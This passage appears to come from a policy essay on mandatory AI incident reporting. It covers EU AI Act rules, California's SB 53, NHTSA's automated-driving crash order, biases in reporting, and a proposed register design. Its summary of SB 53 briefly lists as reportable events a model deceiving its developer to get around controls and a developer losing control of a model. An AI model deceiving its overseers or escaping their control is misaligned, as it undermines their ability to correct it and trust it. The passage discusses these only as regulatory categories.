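A serious incident under the AI Act is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 73 took effect on 2 August 2026 but applies to little so far. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), which amended the Act, kept that date but postponed the rules that define high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

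The guidance, which the Act required by August 2025, is also late. The European Commission published a draft and took comments until November 2025, but Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed it as a draft after the 2026 amendment. The draft covers points that determine what gets reported, such as how a provider should judge whether its system caused the harm.

High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start will be exempt unless their makers substantially modify them, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if unmodified. Until then, most older systems will enter the register only after a redesign. An analyst who did not know about the exemption might conclude that redesigning an old system makes it fail.

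Under the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, makers of AI medical devices report only breaches of fundamental rights through this route, because separate rules already cover deaths and injuries from devices. A table made from Article 73 reports alone would therefore make medical AI appear to violate people's rights but almost never cause deaths.

The invented teenager who talked to a companion chatbot every night might not appear in the reports. Companion chatbots are not among the Act's listed high-risk uses, so the case would more likely come under Article 55. That article requires providers to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, but it covers only the most capable models. If a small company had built the app on its own, less capable model, neither Article 55 nor the high-risk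 reporting rule would clearly require a report.

The American laws would leave the case out as well. As Sidhu and colleagues set out, SB 53 covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
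- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The third kind requires both loss of control and an injury, while the fourth requires no injury. Loss of control would therefore look far more dangerous than deception in California's register, regardless of how often each one hurts people. An earlier version of the RAISE Act required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. New York then adopted California's definition, which at least makes the two registers comparable.

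Outside researchers may see little of what is reported. Mengesha and colleagues point out that reports under the AI Act go to different authorities, with no mandate to consolidate or publish them. Article 73 requires national authorities to notify the Commission of every serious incident, so the Commission could compile a list. The AI Office must publish its decisions on companies that break the rules, but a collection built from those decisions would contain only the incidents that led to enforcement.

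### A company can report only what it notices

The 15-day limit in Article 73 starts when the provider or, in some cases, the organisation using the system becomes aware of the incident. A company that monitors its product closely therefore has more to report than one that does not.

Companies differ in how they find out about problems. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the public safety frameworks of 11 AI developers and found that six clearly described channels for reporting problems. The other five may have internal channels that their frameworks don't clearly describe, but if their channels are weaker, the same legal duty will produce fewer reports from them. Automated monitoring alone would not close this gap. In a study of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents.

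Coverage can be very high when failures are hard to miss. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that American aviation systems capture 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. If coverage stayed between 85% and 97% for every combination of two factors, R could only lie between 0.77 and 1.30. But a chatbot's part in a slow decline is usually harder to notice than a bird strike, and may never occur to anyone.

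Vague or narrow definitions also let companies avoid reporting. Some American states exempted encrypted data from their rules on reporting data breaches. According to research that Wei and Heim describe, companies then failed to report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed the loophole had 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about breaches. Reporting rules can evidently reduce harm, whether or not anyone can use the records to study how risk factors combine.

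### The American order on automated-driving crashes

The longest-running nationwide test of mandatory reporting is Standing General Order 2021-01, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, issued in June 2021. It requires companies to report certain crashes in which an automated system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. California's collision reports are older but cover only one state.

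The order sets different reporting thresholds for driver assistance, in which a person must supervise the car, and automated driving, in which the system does the driving. NHTSA changed both thresholds in June 2025.

| | Driver assistance | Automated driving |
|---|---|---|
| Before June 2025 | Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, a towed vehicle, or a pedestrian or cyclist involved | Almost any crash, however slight |
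| Since June 2025 | The same, except that a tow alone no longer counts | Serious crashes, and minor ones if property damage probably exceeds $1,000 |

Unequal reporting thresholds can create an association that neither technology causes. Suppose that, for both kinds of car, 20% of crashes in the dark and 10% of those in daylight are serious. If companies report all automated-driving crashes but only the serious driver-assistance ones, R for driver assistance and darkness is (0.20 × 1) / (0.10 × 1) = 2, so driver assistance seems to have a particular problem in the dark. If companies reported only serious crashes for both, R would be 1.

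The higher damage threshold in the 2025 amendment may explain part of the fall in self-driving crashes per mile that Mengesha and colleagues estimated between 2024 and 2025. To explain all of it, the amendment would have had to remove about 740 reports in its first six and a half months, more than two-fifths of the crashes expected for the whole year. That seems too many, but an analyst should still compare the two years using only crashes that both versions of the order cover.

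Some cars automatically send crash data to their maker. The maker of a car without this feature may learn of a crash only if the owner complains or a lawyer writes. In roughly the first ten months of required reporting, companies reported 392 crashes involving driver assistance, of which 273 involved Teslas. Tesla had a large number of cars with such systems on the road, and those cars sent it crash data automatically. Both facts could have raised its count, so the count alone can't show whether Teslas were less safe.

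Reports can also distort the severity of crashes when only some makers receive data from their cars. Suppose a maker that receives this data learns of 98% of fatal crashes and 95% of other reportable ones, while a maker that does not learns of 50% and 10%. Even if their crashes are equally deadly, the odds that a reported crash was fatal will be about five times as high for the second maker. Its cars would appear to have fewer but deadlier crashes.

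NHTSA publishes the reports with warnings that access to crash data varies between makers, that several companies may report the same crash, and that it has not verified every report. It also warns against comparing companies, because the order does not require them to say how many cars they have on the road or how far those cars have driven. Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold some of the details that a study of risk factors would need most: the software version, the narrative, and whether the car was operating in the conditions its system was designed for.

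### A specification for a usable register

A register that could support findings about risk factors would need five things that current laws mostly do not require:

1. Companies report the amount of use for each combination of a few agreed factors. For cars these might be light and speed limit, and for chatbots the user's age group and the length of the conversation. Analysts could then calculate the crash rate in the dark that Teoh and colleagues could not.
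2. Every company uses the same threshold, based on an outcome that means the same thing for every product. Airbag deployment is better than towing, because companies also tow robotaxis with slight damage.
3. Companies add a random sample of minor failures and of ordinary operation, and record what fraction they sampled. They check every sampled session in the same way, since a sample of the failures they already know about would inherit any gaps in their monitoring.
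4. Each record includes the route by which the company found the case, such as an automatic flag, a complaint, a lawsuit, a news report or a random check.
5. Coders list every contributing cause, and mark a factor as "unknown" when the evidence is missing instead of treating it as absent.

The third requirement doesn't have to add much paperwork. The table uses the earlier example of 100,000 failures, in which two unrelated factors affect severity. Companies report all the severe failures and a random 2% of the minor ones, so each sampled minor failure counts as 50.

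| | Severe failures reported | Minor failures sampled | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both factors | 700 | 6 | 1,000 |
| A only | 3,600 | 108 | 9,000 |
| B only | 3,600 | 108 | 9,000 |
| Neither | 8,100 | 1,458 | 81,000 |
| Odds ratio | 0.44 | | 1 |

The sample adds 1,680 reports to the 16,000 that the law already required, and corrects the odds ratio from 0.44 to 1. The 95% confidence interval, about 0.74 to 1.35, is wide mainly because the sample contains only six minor failures with both factors. A regulator interested in that combination could ask for a larger share of those failures. Finding minor failures would take far more work than reporting them, because someone has to check sessions in which nobody complained.

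If analysts knew how each failure came to be recorded, they could select cases by that route, as hospital researchers select patients by their reason for admission. For example, they could exclude the cases that came from lawsuits and see whether an association remains among those from random checks. If it disappears, including the lawsuit cases may have created it, though a smaller sample could also fail to show a real association.

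Sidhu and colleagues propose a report template that meets part of this specification. Reporters can select several contributing factors and describe more than one AI system. They can also mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown, then correct them in follow-up reports. The template has no field for the amount of use or for how the reporter discovered the incident, although it does record the reporter's role, which is a partial substitute for the second. By contrast, the Commission's template for general-purpose models has a question about "the likely cause", which invites a single answer.

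Some causes also fit more than one category. An agent's reward function, the formula that scores its behaviour during training, is part of the system but expresses the task, so Ezell and colleagues would let an investigator record it under either heading or both.

Europe could use the AI Act to collect better data. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale, and the 2026 amendment requires the Commission to publish guidance with a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027. Mengesha and colleagues note that the Act prescribes no method for analysing what providers collect. The Commission could use the voluntary template to request random checks and usage data broken down by risk factor.

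### Costs and confidentiality

Serious harm is a small part of what a reporting system could collect. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which less than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused no harm. They therefore recommend supplementing mandatory reports of severe harm with voluntary, non-punitive channels for near misses. They also suggest clear thresholds, short initial reports that companies can complete later, and separate channels for users, employees and companies.

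Voluntary reporting can reveal new hazards, but it is a poor way to measure associations because nobody knows who chose not to report. The best-known voluntary system, the American Aviation Safety Reporting System, has received more than two million reports since 1975. NASA runs it and removes names from the reports, which the aviation regulator generally cannot use to punish anyone. A similar system for railways attracted only 23 of about 800 companies. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to take part, because these developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details.

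Firms and professionals often say that fear of liability is one reason they don't report failures. In a survey of healthcare workers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to file reports if courts could not obtain them. Firms that expect lawsuits may also keep fewer records. That would damage a register more than failing to report would, because no later audit could recover the missing details. The Commission has tried to reassure AI companies by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Wei and Heim suggest that lawmakers decide in advance whether reports can be used in court.

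Another objection to reporting laws is the paperwork they create. Wei and Heim cite American rules on cybersecurity incidents as a warning because 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which duplicate each other. Sidhu and colleagues add that a wider duty to report would also burden the authorities that have to read the reports. Neither paper estimates whether the benefits would justify these burdens for AI, and most of Wei and Heim's evidence comes from other industries.

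Privacy is the hardest objection to answer, because studying age and conversation length means recording both. Sidhu and colleagues warn that attackers can sometimes identify people even after a company removes names from its data. A regulator could reduce the risk by keeping transcripts private and publishing only the number of sessions and failures for each combination of factors. Those counts would be enough to calculate the failure rates and odds ratios discussed here. However, the regulator might have to merge or withhold very small groups, which would leave the rarest combinations missing again.
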